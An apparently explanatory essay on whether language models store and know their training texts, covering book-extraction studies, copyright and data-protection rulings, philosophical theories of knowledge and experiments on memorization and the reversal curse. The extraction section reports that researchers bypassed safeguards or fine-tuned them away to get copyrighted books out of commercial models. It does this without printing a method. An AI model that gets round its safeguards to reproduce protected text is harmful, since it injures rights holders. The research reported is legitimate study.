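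A six-token prompt can carry about 100 bits. The novel has a little over 100,000 tokens, so encoding it at the rate Llama 2 achieves on Wikipedia would take about 280,000 bits. The prompt therefore can't have supplied the book, and the chapter headings add very little. One remaining difference is that the model wrote "Mom" where the researchers' reference copy has the British "Mum". The model had evidently memorized the American edition, so some of the apparent errors may match that edition.

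This is a single extreme case, and Cooper and colleagues say it isn't representative of most books they tested. But it does refute the claim that a model can hold only general patterns. It also gives a way to judge other extraction results, by how much of the text the researchers had to put in.

### Do the commercial systems contain books too?

Companies that sell access to a model can train it to refuse requests for training text and can filter what it generates. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial systems in August and September 2025. They gave each one a sentence or two from the start of a book, asked for the exact continuation, and kept asking for more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied, and the researchers recovered 76.8% of the first *Harry Potter* book from Gemini and 70.3% from Grok. They had to bypass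 safeguards on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 first. They then recovered 95.8% of the book from Claude, but only 4.0% from GPT-4.1, which refused to continue after the first chapter.

These percentages count only long, nearly verbatim stretches, so chance can't explain them. They can't be used to rank the four models, because the researchers used different settings for each, and GPT-4.1's refusal after one chapter is little evidence of what its weights contain. The researchers also mostly chose books that Llama 3.1 70B was known to have memorized, which made success more likely. Even so, most experiments on the eleven copyrighted books recovered 10% or less, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced two of the books almost in full.

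In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026; not the Liu who wrote *Infini-gram*) gave GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 some further training, which weakened their safeguards. They then prompted the models with plot summaries of short excerpts from 81 copyrighted books that were not part of the further training. They report recovering up to 85–90% of a book, with single verbatim stretches of more than 460 words. Before the further training, GPT-4o had averaged about 7% and had never reproduced more than 26 words in a row.

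The long stretches are strong evidence of memorization. The headline percentage is much weaker evidence, as Cooper (2026), who co-wrote the other two book studies, explains in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*. The percentage counts every run of five matching words, pooled over 100 attempts at each excerpt, and a phrase like "two cups on the table" could turn up in anybody's prose. The summaries also gave the models the names, the events and their order, and often some of the book's own phrases. The researchers removed five-word matches that also appeared in the prompt, but a model can assemble a match from words scattered through a summary.

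Cooper's best evidence comes from one of the study's control experiments. Liu and colleagues trained GPT-4o on machine-written stories instead of real books, and it still scored 19.4% on *The Handmaid's Tale*, although the longest passage it reproduced verbatim was 18 words. They treat this as almost no extraction. If so, a score of 19.4% can't also mean that a model has memorized a fifth of a book.

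Their paper breaks the matches down by length, which allows a more cautious reading. In the tests on authors whom the further training had not covered, only 5.6% of the matched words belonged to stretches of 50 words or more. By a rough calculation, that is less than 3% of the average book. For Neil Gaiman's *Coraline*, however, such stretches covered 68.9% of the book when the model was GPT-4o, and objections to counting short phrases don't affect that figure. The paper also reports controls that compare the books with unrelated books and with text generated for them. Those controls address coincidental matches, but they don't show how much the summaries revealed. Cooper would have liked the whole procedure to be run on books published after the models' training.

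The study compared Meta's base and assistant versions of Llama 3.1 405B. On the five-word measure, the base version scored as high as 92%. The assistant version scored between 10.5% and 24.5% on the same books, and further training raised its scores to between 49.7% and 80.3%. The measure's weakness affects these absolute figures, but the pattern suggests that training a model to behave as an assistant mostly hides memorized text rather than removing it from the weights. If so, an assistant's failure to recite a book is poor evidence that the model no longer contains the text.

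### How courts and regulators have answered

A model's weights are numbers, but that doesn't rule out their containing copies of the training text, since an e-book is also stored as numbers. Technology companies have told regulators that the weights contain no copies. In 2023, for example, OpenAI wrote to the US Copyright Office that its models consist of large strings of numbers and don't store copies of the information they learn from.

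The Munich Regional Court ruled on this argument on 11 November 2025. GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters, had sued OpenAI over song lyrics that ChatGPT reproduced. The court held that the model contained a reproduction of the lyrics, even though the weights held them only as probability values. According to Ahmed and colleagues, the ruling was under appeal in January 2026.

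In the same month the English High Court ruled the opposite way in *Getty Images v Stability AI*, a case about photographs and Stable Diffusion. The judge found that "Stable Diffusion does not itself store the data on which it was trained", so the model was not an infringing copy. The two courts considered different works, models and evidence, so they could both be right about their own case. Liu and colleagues think the English court might well have decided differently if Getty had shown that the weights retained copies. The judge's sentence is hard to reconcile with the photograph of Ann Graham Lotz if it is read as a general statement about Stable Diffusion.

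American courts have not yet decided whether a model is a copy of what it has memorized. They have rejected the broader claim that a model is automatically a derivative work of everything in its training data, and the extraction studies support them, since little text from most books can be recovered from the models. Cooper and Grimmelmann argue that a model that has memorized a work is a "copy" of it under US copyright law, but leave open whether that copy infringes. *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (2026) argues that proof of memorization is not enough to prove copying in the legal sense.

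If a model is a copy of a book, every download of its weights may count as distributing that book. In the United States, damages can reach $150,000 per infringed work even without proof of actual loss, and courts can order infringing copies destroyed, which might include the model.

European data protection authorities have had a similar disagreement about personal data. In July 2024 the Hamburg authority argued in a discussion paper that language models contain no personal data, because they hold only abstracted fragments of language and the relations between them. On this view, storing a model doesn't count as processing anyone's data, although using it still could. This argument about format is too broad, because it would also show that Llama 3.1 70B doesn't contain *Harry Potter*. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, took a different view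 in its Opinion 28/2024 that December. It said that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous and that authorities have to decide case by case. A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of getting personal data out of it is insignificant, whether deliberately or by accident through ordinary questions.

### Is a work in the model only if it is easy to get out?

Lemley and Cooper think that under current law, American courts will most likely settle on a practical test of this kind, in which a model contains a copy of a particular work only if that work is straightforward to extract. They find this unsatisfying as policy and suggest changes. They disclose that Lemley has represented defendants in some of the lawsuits they discuss, including authors' cases against Meta and Anthropic, and that he had no clients as of July 2026.

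Some cases are easy under this test. Llama 3.1 70B contains *Harry Potter*, because six tokens and a short program are enough to extract it, and it doesn't contain *Sandman Slim*. *Beloved* is harder, since most of it comes out only if the user keeps supplying long passages of the novel. Cooper estimates that generating the text of the 81 books in the finetuning study cost about $11,500 with GPT-4o alone. It is hard to call that straightforward, especially since much of the output was scattered fragments that nobody could put in order without owning the book. The test also leaves it unclear what to do about a company that keeps a memorized book behind a reliable filter, because the book is easy to extract from the weights but customers can use only the filtered product.

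The test is too narrow as an account of what a model stores, and Lemley and Cooper don't offer it as one. They insist that memorized text is in the weights whether or not anyone can extract it, just as a locked safe contains its documents. A court may have good reasons to care how easily people can extract the text. But a single successful extraction from a short prompt is enough to show that storing probabilities can amount to storing a text, although it shows this only for the extracted passage.

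Extracting a passage doesn't show whether the model understands what it states, any more than it would for a hard disk. A failed extraction also doesn't show that the model has retained nothing about a book's content. When Lemley and Cooper gave the model the first few sentences of *Sandman Slim*, it continued with text that Kadrey never wrote. But in that text the narrator introduces himself as James Stark and says that his friends call him Sandman Slim. Both names are correct, and neither was in the prompt. The model may have learned them from reviews or a publisher's blurb, but either way it had retained something about the book.

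## What does it take to know what a text says, and how could one test it?

Knowing what a text says must take more than storing its words, since a library stores every word of its books and nobody thinks it knows what they say. Philosophers disagree about what else is needed.

People can also memorize words without understanding them. In November 2024 Nigel Richards, a professional Scrabble player from New Zealand, won the Spanish-language world championship, losing one of his 24 games. Graham-McLay (2024), in *A New Zealander studied for a year to win the Spanish world*, reports that he speaks no Spanish and had started memorizing the Spanish word list a year earlier. He had already won the French title in 2015, after studying the French list for nine weeks, and again in 2018. Richards never speaks to reporters, so much of this comes from his friend Liz Fagerlund, a Scrabble official. WGBH's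 *Winner of French Scrabble Title Does Not Speak French* (2015) quotes her saying that he "just learnt the words" and won't know what they mean. In The World's *The new French-language Scrabble champion doesn’t speak French* (2015), the journalist Stefan Fatsis said he suspected that Richards had memorized the letter strings without the definitions.

A Scrabble list specifies which strings players may put on the board, and Richards knows this better than almost anyone, but he apparently doesn't know what the words mean. Scrabble results don't reveal this gap, since Benjamín Olaizola, the runner-up in the Spanish championship, speaks Spanish and won only 18 games. A test of understanding therefore has to include tasks at which understanding helps.

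A closer parallel to a language model would be somebody who had memorized a whole Spanish encyclopedia without learning Spanish. This person would know the entry on Burundi word for word, but they couldn't tell you where Burundi is.

### Knowledge without a knower

The philosopher Karl Popper thought that a library contains knowledge. In *Epistemology Without a Knowing Subject*, Popper (1968) distinguishes knowledge as a state of somebody's mind from objective knowledge, or "knowledge without a knower", which consists of theories, problems and arguments. He supports the objective kind with two thought experiments in which all machines and tools are gone, along with everything people had learned about making and using them. In the first, the libraries survive and people can still learn from books, so civilisation may get going again after much suffering. In the second, the libraries are gone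 too, and recovery takes many millennia. People have lost the same learning in both cases, so the difference must come from the books.

Popper also imagines a computer that prints volumes of logarithms that nobody ever reads. He argues that each figure is still objective knowledge because somebody could understand it.

By Popper's standard, a model's weights contain objective knowledge wherever somebody could get a text or a fact out of them and understand it. This doesn't support the argument that a model knows what its corpus says, because objective knowledge doesn't require anyone or anything to know it. It doesn't have to be true either. Popper counts the contents of almost any book, "true or false, useful or useless", so if a corpus put Burundi north of Rwanda in one place and south of it in another, both claims would count.

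### Carrying information and knowing

Fred Dretske drew a sharper line between storing and knowing in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981). He started from Shannon's theory, which measures amounts of information, but he wanted to say which information a signal carries as well as how much. Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, gives this definition. A signal $r$ carries the information that $s$ is $F$ if and only if

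$$P(s \text{ is } F \mid r, k) = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad P(s \text{ is } F \mid k) < 1$$

where $k$ is what the receiver already knows. A fuel gauge carries the information that there is fuel in the tank only if, given the reading, it is certain that there is some. The connection can't be a coincidence. A thermometer in one room carries no information about the room next door, even if both happen to be at the same temperature, because its reading doesn't depend on the other room.

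Information in this sense can be on a printed page or a magnetic disk whether or not anyone knows how to extract it. Knowing also requires belief. As Jaeger (2004) summarises Dretske's condition, somebody knows that $s$ is $F$ if they believe it and the information that $s$ is $F$ causes or sustains the belief. A disk with the corpus on it carries plenty of information but knows nothing, because it has no beliefs.

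This definition shows that the claim that a model stores "the corpus's information" is ambiguous. When researchers compress a text or estimate a model's capacity, they count the bits needed to specify the wording. The false sentence "Burundi is north of Rwanda" takes about as many bits as the true sentence "Burundi is south of Rwanda". But in Dretske's sense the false sentence carries no information about where Burundi is, because a sentence can carry the information that something is so only if it is so. A model could therefore store every bit of a text without getting any information about the world from it.

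Weights can carry information about the text much more easily than information about the world. Cooper and colleagues' tests on newly published books suggest that if a model gives a high probability to a long, unusual passage, that passage was almost certainly in its training corpus. Whether the weights also carry the information that Burundi is south of Rwanda depends on whether the people who wrote about it would have written something else if Burundi were somewhere else.

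Dretske requires a probability of 1, which makes this condition hard to meet. He argues that lower thresholds don't give knowledge. If you draw a ball from a bag with 94 red balls and 6 white ones, you can't know from that alone that yours is red. Errors also add up along a chain. Between Burundi and a model's answer there might be a geographer, an encyclopedia, a website, the training process and the draw of a token. If each of the five preserved the truth with a probability of 0.91, and errors never cancelled out, the chain would preserve it with a probability of only 0.62. Suppes, in *Probability and information*, thinks the demand for certainty is a mistake, but not one fatal to Dretske's general plan. For language models, Suppes's view seems more useful. With a threshold of 1, hardly anything on the web would carry information about the world, and the definition would rule out most human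 readers along with the models.

### What else could knowing require?

Dretske adds a belief with the right cause. Other philosophers add different things, which would make different demands of a language model.

One proposal, which goes back to Plato, is that knowledge is justified true belief. To know that Burundi is south of Rwanda, you have to believe it, it has to be true, and you need a good reason for believing it. Edmund Gettier showed in a 1963 paper that this isn't enough. In a well-known example like Gettier's, John sees what looks like a sheep and concludes that there is a sheep in the field. The animal is a dog, but a sheep happens to be out of sight behind it. John's belief is true and he has a reason for it, yet he is right only by luck.

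The same thing could happen to a model. Suppose a blogger mixes up Rwanda and Uganda on a map, sees Burundi below Uganda, and writes that Burundi is south of Rwanda. A model trained on that page would give the right answer and might cite its source, but both the blogger and the model would be right by luck. A single bad page hardly matters for a fact as well documented as this one, but it matters more for obscure facts that appear on only one or two pages.

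Under Alvin Goldman's reliabilism, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, such as good eyesight in daylight, even if the believer can't explain why the process works. A model would therefore need a reliable way of producing answers, but wouldn't need to give reasons for them. However, it is hard to decide what counts as one process. In Li's tests, models did far better on well-known facts than on obscure ones. Answering factual questions from the weights is mediocre if treated as a single process, but if answering questions about famous places is a process of its own, it is excellent, and a model may well know where Burundi is while knowing very little about minor computer scientists.

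Linda Zagzebski takes a more demanding view. She defines knowledge as belief that comes from acts of intellectual virtue. These virtues aim at truth, and the believer has to reach the truth because of them. She describes a judge who follows an impeccable procedure and convicts the wrong man, after which somebody secretly swaps the prisoner for the real killer. The judge sentences the right man, but because of the swap, not the judge's good conduct. It is hard to say what would count as aiming at truth in a language model. Pretraining rewards matching the text, whether or not the text is true, while training on checked answers rewards correctness, at least in mathematics. Ernest Sosa's version of the theory would be easier to apply, because he describes an intellectual virtue as any quality that helps someone get more truths than errors.

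Timothy Williamson thinks it is a mistake to try to break knowledge down into belief plus other conditions. He takes knowledge to be a basic state of mind that one can be in only if the thing known is true. If he is right, researchers can't test a model for knowledge by checking each condition separately. They would have to ask whether models have states that function as knowledge does in people, for example as evidence for further conclusions.

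Robert Stalnaker ties these questions to action. To believe something, he wrote in 1984, is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy your desires if it and your other beliefs were true. Knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda would then mean having that information available for whatever it bears on, such as planning a route or spotting a misprinted map. Richards passes this test for which strings are legal, but the person who recites the Spanish encyclopedia fails it for nearly everything in the book. A model that could complete one sentence about Burundi and do nothing else with the fact would fail too. (Weaker notions are also available, such as Martin Davies's tacit knowledge, which requires only an internal structure that realises a rule and causes behaviour, or Yildirim and Paul's instrumental knowledge, which consists in reliable success at tasks by means of next-token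 prediction.)

### Does Llama 3 know that platypuses are mammals?

Many researchers credit a model with knowing a fact if it correctly completes a sentence such as "The capital of Germany is __". This is a weak test, because the same model may answer "Berlin" here and "Hamburg" after "The city which is the capital of Germany is called __". Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, tried to set a better standard by turning five philosophical accounts of knowledge into conditions for language models. Two of the five come from philosophers not yet mentioned. Crispin Sartwell holds that knowledge is true belief, provided the belief fits into a system of beliefs. J. L. Austin, as Fierro and colleagues read him, holds that knowing something means being able to make correct and relevant assertions about it.

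Four of the five conditions (all but the one for basic knowledge) require the model to "believe" the statement, which means having high confidence in it compared with the alternatives. The researchers then tried some of the conditions on the assistant version of Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, using the statement "Platypuses are mammals":

| Account | The model knows a statement if | Llama 3 on platypuses |
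|---|---|---|
| True belief (Sartwell) | it is true, the model believes it and everything that follows from it, and the model believes nothing that implies the opposite | Fails |
| Justified true belief (credited to Nozick) | it is true, the model believes it, and there is a rationale or source for the belief | Passes |
| Basic knowledge (credited to Williamson) | it is in the model's "knowledge bank" | Not tested |
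| Virtue (Zagzebski) | it is true, the model believes it, and only truthfulness motivates the belief | Not tested |
| Prediction (Austin) | it is true, and the model probably believes both it and the relevant things that follow from it | Passes |

The model answered that platypuses are mammals, have fur and lay eggs, but it answered no to "Do mammals lay eggs?" Fierro and colleagues concluded that the model believes something that implies platypuses aren't mammals, so it fails the true-belief test. It passes the prediction test because "mammals do not lay eggs" is true in most cases. For the justification test, they asked for a step-by-step explanation, and the model answered that platypuses produce milk and belong to the monotremes, a group of mammals that lay eggs.

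This last answer makes the failure look less serious. Someone who says that birds fly and that penguins are birds that can't fly isn't usually contradicting themselves, because "birds fly" allows for exceptions. The model's "no" about mammals can be read the same way, and its explanation shows that it could state the exception. A better question would have been whether *all* mammals give birth to live young.

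The true-belief condition is also too strict for humans. If knowing something meant believing everything that follows from it, nobody could know the axioms of arithmetic without believing every theorem they imply. Sartwell doesn't seem to demand this much. In the passage that Fierro and colleagues quote, he says only that believing Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number greater than two is the sum of two primes) requires some related beliefs.

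The justification test, in contrast, may be too easy. The model wrote its explanation on request, and it could have produced "yes" without going through any of those steps. The explanation also wrongly describes a venomous spur on the hind leg as a feature of some reptiles, which Fierro and colleagues don't mention. The conclusion doesn't depend on this mistake, but it illustrates their warning that reasoning steps need verification. They offer the platypus case only as a very simple example of how the definitions differ.

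Two of the five accounts don't match the philosophers they are credited to. Robert Nozick designed his account in *Philosophical Explanations* (1981) to do without justification. He holds that you know a true statement if you believe it, wouldn't believe it if it were false, and would still believe it if circumstances were slightly different but it remained true. (Fierro and colleagues also write that Gettier challenged Nozick's definition, but Gettier's paper came out 18 years earlier.) On Nozick's account, a model's explanation of its answer wouldn't settle whether it knows the answer. Researchers would have to find out whether the model would have answered differently if the fact had been different. They can't change real facts, but they can train two small models on corpora that differ in one invented fact. If the models' answers differed accordingly, this would show that a model's answers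 depend on its corpus, but not that the corpus would have been different if the real facts had been.

Fierro and colleagues describe Williamson's view less accurately. They say that he makes truth relative to the agent, and they drop the rule that only truths can be known. On the most extreme reading they consider, a model knows whatever it outputs. Williamson's *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000) defends nearly the opposite view, that only truths can be known and that knowing something takes more than asserting it. Fierro and colleagues sensibly advise against using their version as a test, but that is no reason to reject Williamson's own view.

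### What philosophers and computer scientists think

Fierro and colleagues also asked 105 people, about half of them philosophers and just over a third computer scientists, how far they agreed with a statement of each definition. The virtue account did best, with 62% of philosophers and 57% of computer scientists agreeing. Justified true belief came next, with 47% and 57%. The groups disagreed about true belief, which 52% of computer scientists accepted and 49% of philosophers rejected. Most philosophers (60%) rejected the prediction account, which surprised Fierro and colleagues because it is close to how researchers test models in practice. They suspect that the word "useful" in the question misled some people. The survey's version of basic knowledge did worst, with 84% of philosophers and 57% of computer scientists rejecting it, but for the reasons above, this doesn't show that they reject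 Williamson's view.

Nobody knows how to test the most popular definition. It depends on intellectual virtue, and Fierro and colleagues say that identifying this in a model is an open question.

The survey then turned to language models themselves:

| Question | Group | Yes | No | Undecided or question unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do language models know things now? | Philosophers | 11% | 54% | 35% |
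| | Computer scientists | 34% | 31% | 35% |
| Could they in theory? | Philosophers | 24% | 33% | 43% |
| | Computer scientists | 55% | 21% | 24% |

Only 22% of the philosophers and 7% of the computer scientists surveyed ruled out knowledge in non-humans generally, but the question deliberately left open whether this included animals. Fierro and colleagues conclude that models have the potential to know "in some sense". This fits the computer scientists' answers better than the philosophers', since more philosophers said no than yes when asked whether models could know things even in theory.

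These percentages come from about 53 philosophers and 38 computer scientists, so the 11% of philosophers who said yes amount to about six people. The researchers recruited volunteers through mailing lists and their own contacts, and the volunteers were judging models from 2024 or earlier. The answers are decent evidence that the two professions disagree, but weak evidence of exactly how much, and they don't show which side is right.

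### A machine that looks up every reply

The platypus test used only the model's answers. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argues that even perfect answers wouldn't be enough to show that a system is intelligent.

Block asks us to imagine every conversation that two people could type in an hour, taking turns with one sentence each. The number is enormous but finite, because a person can type only so many strings in that time. A team of programmers picks out all the conversations in which one side's contributions make sense, perhaps by deciding what Block's Aunt Bertha would say, and records them on tape. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with it, chooses one at random and outputs its second sentence. When the judge replies, the machine finds a conversation that begins with those three sentences and outputs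 the fourth, and so on until the hour is up.

This machine would respond sensibly to anything the judge could type. Block thinks it nevertheless has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every reply in advance. He compares it to a chess player named Jones, who plays brilliantly against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. People stop thinking Jones is a genius when they find out how he does it, even though his moves are just as good.

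The example works as well for knowledge as for intelligence. If asked which country lies south of Rwanda, the machine would output "Burundi". It would also answer correctly if the question were reworded, reversed or made part of a puzzle, because the programmers would have anticipated all of these. The knowledge of African geography appears to be the programmers'. Block says something similar about a person who memorizes responses in Chinese but understands only English. That person does roughly what Richards did, but takes it much further.

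Block claims that some ways of producing sensible answers don't count as intelligent, so how a system arrives at its answers matters as well as what they are. He doesn't require the system to work like a human brain, and he allows that Martians with quite different mental processes could be as intelligent as we are.

Not everyone accepts this. *Behaviorism and psychologism* argues that the machine's lack of intelligence lies in its linguistic behaviour rather than in the process behind it. The computer scientist Drew McDermott raises a different objection in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (2013), where he points out that the table needn't come from a team of writers. If it is possible to write a program that models a human mind, that program could in principle be converted automatically into a table with the same replies. The table would be an optimised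 version of the program, and McDermott sees no reason to deny it whatever mental states we would grant the original. He thinks people dismiss the table because they look at the trivial program that searches it and ignore what is in it.

McDermott's argument makes it less obvious that the lookup machine knows nothing. But he has to ask how the table came about, so his argument doesn't show that the replies alone are enough.

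### A table too large for the universe

Block's own rough estimate is that an hour's conversation would require $10^{1500}$ strings, more than there are particles in the universe. McDermott's estimate is more careful. He limits the judge to 500 characters per turn, made up mostly of the 10,000 most common words, with a few invented words and punctuation marks. This still leaves about $3.3 \times 10^{367}$ possible inputs for a single turn. The observable universe has a volume of about $2 \times 10^{185}$ cubic Planck lengths (the Planck length is about $10^{-35}$ metres, far smaller than any particle physicists have measured). Even with one entry in every such volume, the universe would have room for only about one in $10^{182}$ of the entries needed for the first turn. For a conversation of 50 turns, McDermott puts the size of the table at about $10^{17,500}$ entries. (His own figures multiply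 out to $10^{18,350}$, but the universe is too small either way.)

Block replies that his argument doesn't require anyone to build the machine. If intelligence is *defined* as the capacity to give sensible answers, one conceivable counterexample refutes the definition. This seems right, and the same reasoning would apply to a definition of knowledge as the capacity to give correct answers.

Correct answers are, however, much stronger evidence about real systems than the thought experiment suggests, because their storage is limited. At 3.6 bits per weight, the largest Llama 3.1 model could hold about 180 gigabytes. That is too little to store a reply to every question, so if the model handles a wide range of new questions well, we can infer without looking inside it that it must work out many of its answers from something more compact.

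A compact model might rely on general rules, memorized passages, superficial cues that happen to work, or some mixture of these, so its compactness doesn't show that it has knowledge. Block suggested a hybrid machine with a few stored conversations and a "bag of tricks", like those in ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's program from the 1960s. ELIZA imitated a psychiatrist by picking out keywords, so that any mention of a father led to a stock question about the user's father. McDermott thought that programs of this sort were ridiculously easy to expose, because they can't reason or keep to a topic. That isn't true of current models, but a model could still use shortcuts in one area and something better in another.

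The size limit also doesn't prevent a model from memorizing a short test. Suppose a test has 1,400 questions, as many as Li's, and each takes 30 tokens including the answer. Compressed at the rate Llama 2 achieved on Wikipedia, the test would take about 118,000 bits, which would fit into about 33,000 weights. A model with 8 billion weights has more than 200,000 times that many. If the questions and answers are on the web, a perfect score may mean only that the model has become a very small version of Block's machine for those questions.

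### Five tests, and how they can mislead

The best way to rule out memorized answers is to control what is in the corpus. Experimenters can invent facts, train a model on one wording of them, and then ask about them in other wordings, as Allen-Zhu and Li did. With a finished commercial model, they can ask questions written after its training data was collected, or give the same questions to a model that was never trained on the text. If both models do equally well, the answers show little about what the first one took from the text.

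The opposite mistake is to conclude that a model doesn't know something because it doesn't give the answer. An assistant may refuse to answer, and a base model may respond to a question with another question. Before drawing that conclusion, researchers should ask the question in several formats, have the model choose between possible answers as well as produce one, and compare the base model with the assistant.

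Which tests matter most depends on the account of knowledge. Rewording, reversal and inference tests show whether a model can use what it has stored, as Stalnaker's account and the prediction account require. Block's machine would pass these tests, so a test of internal causes is also needed. Confidence matters most for reliabilism, because it may help separate the questions a model answers reliably from those on which it guesses. The table below uses "Burundi is south of Rwanda" as the example.

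| Test | What passing suggests | What failing suggests | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rewording:** ask "Which country borders Rwanda to the south?" and then the same thing in other words | The model isn't tied to one wording | It may have stored only a phrase | The corpus may contain every version of the question. An ambiguous or odd version may cause a failure by itself. |
| **Reversal:** ask what lies to the north of Burundi | The model can use the relation from either end | It may have learned a one-way association between words | The corpus may state the fact in both directions. A model may recognise the right answer but fail to produce it. |
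| **Inference:** ask which of the two countries is nearer the equator (both lie south of it) | The model can combine the fact with others | The fact may be isolated from everything else | The corpus may state the conclusion. The model may have the fact but lack the other premise or make a reasoning error, and a loosely worded question can create a false contradiction, as with the platypus. |
| **Internal cause:** find the parts of the network that contribute to the answer, change them, and see whether related answers change too | The answer comes from something that represents the fact, rather than from a cue in the question | The model may be guessing or using a shortcut | Researchers may find only one of several routes to the answer, or damage something unrelated. |
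| **Confidence:** over many questions, compare how confident the model is with how often it is right | Its confidence separates what it has retained from guesses | Correct answers may be mixed with lucky ones | A model that gives each of four options 25% is perfectly calibrated and knows nothing. Later training can distort the confidence of a model that has the facts. |

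## Can a model store a text and still be unable to say what it says?

Allen-Zhu and Li tested whether a model can answer questions about a text it has memorized, using the invented biographies that led to the estimate of about 2 bits per weight. One of their models could complete 100,000 biographies almost perfectly but correctly answered only about one in ten simple questions about the people in them.

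### A hundred thousand invented people

In the basic version of the experiment, each person has one biography. Its six sentences give one detail each, always in the same order from birth date to place of work. Allen-Zhu and Li trained a GPT-2-style model with 124 million weights on only these biographies, going through them 540 times. By the end, the model predicted the first token of each detail correctly more than 99% of the time.

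They then trained the model further on questions and answers about half of the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?", and tested it on the other half, whose biographies it had memorized without being trained on any questions about them. Anya doesn't exist, so the model couldn't have learned her birth city from any other text. There is also no fact about her to know, so the test concerns only the biography's wording and content.

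The score on the second half depended on how much the biographies varied in pretraining:

| Biographies of each person | Order of the sentences | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| One | Fixed | 9.7% |
| Five, in different words | Fixed | 41% |
| Five, in the same words | Shuffled | 70% |
| Five, in different words | Shuffled | 96.6% |

Even the 9.7% overstates the model's ability. It got a third of the birth dates right, probably because they came straight after the name, and it could get about 14% of the workplaces right by always answering New York. Allen-Zhu and Li also trained a model with 682 million weights for 1,350 passes through the biographies, but it did no better. The further training did teach the models the question format, since they could answer nearly every question about the first half, but they had memorized those answers as well.

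### Where the fact becomes attached to the name

To find out what had gone wrong, Allen-Zhu and Li used probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict a person's details from the numbers inside the network at a chosen point in the text. If the model has learned that Anya works for Meta, a probe should be able to predict "Meta" from the numbers right after her name.

In the model trained on one fixed biography per person, the probe for the employer was right about 2% of the time after the person's name, and still about 2% after the birth date, the birth city and the university. Its accuracy rose to nearly 100% only just before the employer's name. The model had apparently learned something like "the person born on October 2, 1996 in Princeton, who studied communications at MIT, works for Meta". This rule works for completing the biography, where all of those details come before the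 employer, but not for answering a question that mentions only Anya's name.

Shuffling the sentences breaks this rule, because the employer may then come first or last, and only the name always comes before it. In the model trained on five reworded and shuffled biographies, the probes found all six details with almost perfect accuracy immediately after the name. A second kind of probe, which gave the network only the name, worked well on the models that answered questions well and badly on the others.

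Real training text contains more help than the basic version of the experiment. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed questions about half the people into pretraining from the start, the score with one fixed biography per person rose to 86.6%. Developers sometimes put instructions and answers into the earlier stages of training, as the Olmo 3 team did. Allen-Zhu and Li also tried adding 100,000 "celebrities" with five varied biographies each. This raised the score on ordinary people, who still had only one biography each, from 4.4% to 86.8%, even though the questions in later training were only about the celebrities. The model seems to have learned from the celebrity biographies to associate details with names. Adding a general collection of encyclopedia articles and books did not have this effect.

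*How do language models learn facts?* (2025) reuses the biographies and also treats varied text as crucial for a model to gain knowledge rather than just memorize. It cites evidence that small models trained on the biographies store and use facts much as large language models do, which makes it somewhat more likely that the result isn't limited to small models.

### Giving the date but not using it

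Even a model that can answer questions about a fact may be unable to do anything else with it. For a companion paper, Allen-Zhu and Li took the model trained on five shuffled biographies, which could give almost everyone's birth date, and asked questions that needed one more step. Was Anya born in an even-numbered month? Was she born in a later month than Sabrina? Does her major rank above Sabrina's, in an arbitrary ranking of 100 subjects that the model had to learn? They trained it on such questions about 10,000 people and tested it on others:

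| Question | Guessing | Answering at once | Writing down the month or major first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even month? | 50.0% | 75.9% | 94.2% |
| Later month? | 54.2% | 65.4% | 87.7% |
| Higher-ranked major? | 50.5% | 52.5% | 88.8% |

Only twelve months had to be sorted into odd and even, so 10,000 examples should have been plenty. For the majors, the model scored barely above guessing even with 2.5 million examples. Training the model with written steps didn't help much either when it later had to answer without them.

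GPT-4 had similar trouble in 2023. It gave celebrities' birth dates correctly 99% of the time, but did worse when it had to answer immediately which of two celebrities was born first. It was right for 71.1% of pairs born between 1900 and 1950, and for 52.3% of pairs born between 1900 and 1910. Allen-Zhu and Li suspect that the second group was smaller in the training data. The dates in that group are also closer together, which may have made the comparison harder.

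Current assistants often write out their reasoning before they answer, which hides the problem. To test what the weights alone can do, researchers have to prevent the model from writing out its reasoning first.

### The reversal curse

The biographies all begin with the name. When Allen-Zhu and Li listed a person's details and asked for the name, the models almost never produced even the first name. This happened with every version in which the name came first, including the five shuffled biographies that had worked well for ordinary questions.

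Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, found the same thing independently and gave it its name. They invented celebrities with descriptions, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and trained GPT-3 further on them. For 30 celebrities the name always came before the description, and for another 30 it always came after. Each fact appeared in 30 paraphrases that kept this order. A third group appeared both ways round, to give the model a chance to learn that such sentences are reversible. The largest version of GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, scored as follows:

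| Order in training | Questions in the same order | Questions in reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

(The 50.0% is lower partly because a long description is harder to match exactly than a name.)

A score of zero could mean that the right name was only slightly less probable than the name the model gave. Berglund and colleagues therefore compared the probability of the right name with that of a randomly chosen one in four sizes of GPT-3, and found no detectable difference. In these tests, training on "Daphne Barrington is the director" did not detectably raise the probability of her name as the answer to who the director was.

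The researchers also tested GPT-4 on real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, which gave them 1,573 pairs of parent and child. When they gave it the parent and asked for the child, it succeeded for only 33% of these pairs, even though they counted one correct answer in ten attempts as a success. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, but couldn't name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son.

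The GPT-4 result is weaker evidence than the experiment with invented celebrities. OpenAI may have trained GPT-4 to avoid revealing information about private individuals, and nobody outside the company knows how often GPT-4's training text names the parent before the child. But base versions of Meta's first Llama models, which had no such training, showed the same imbalance.

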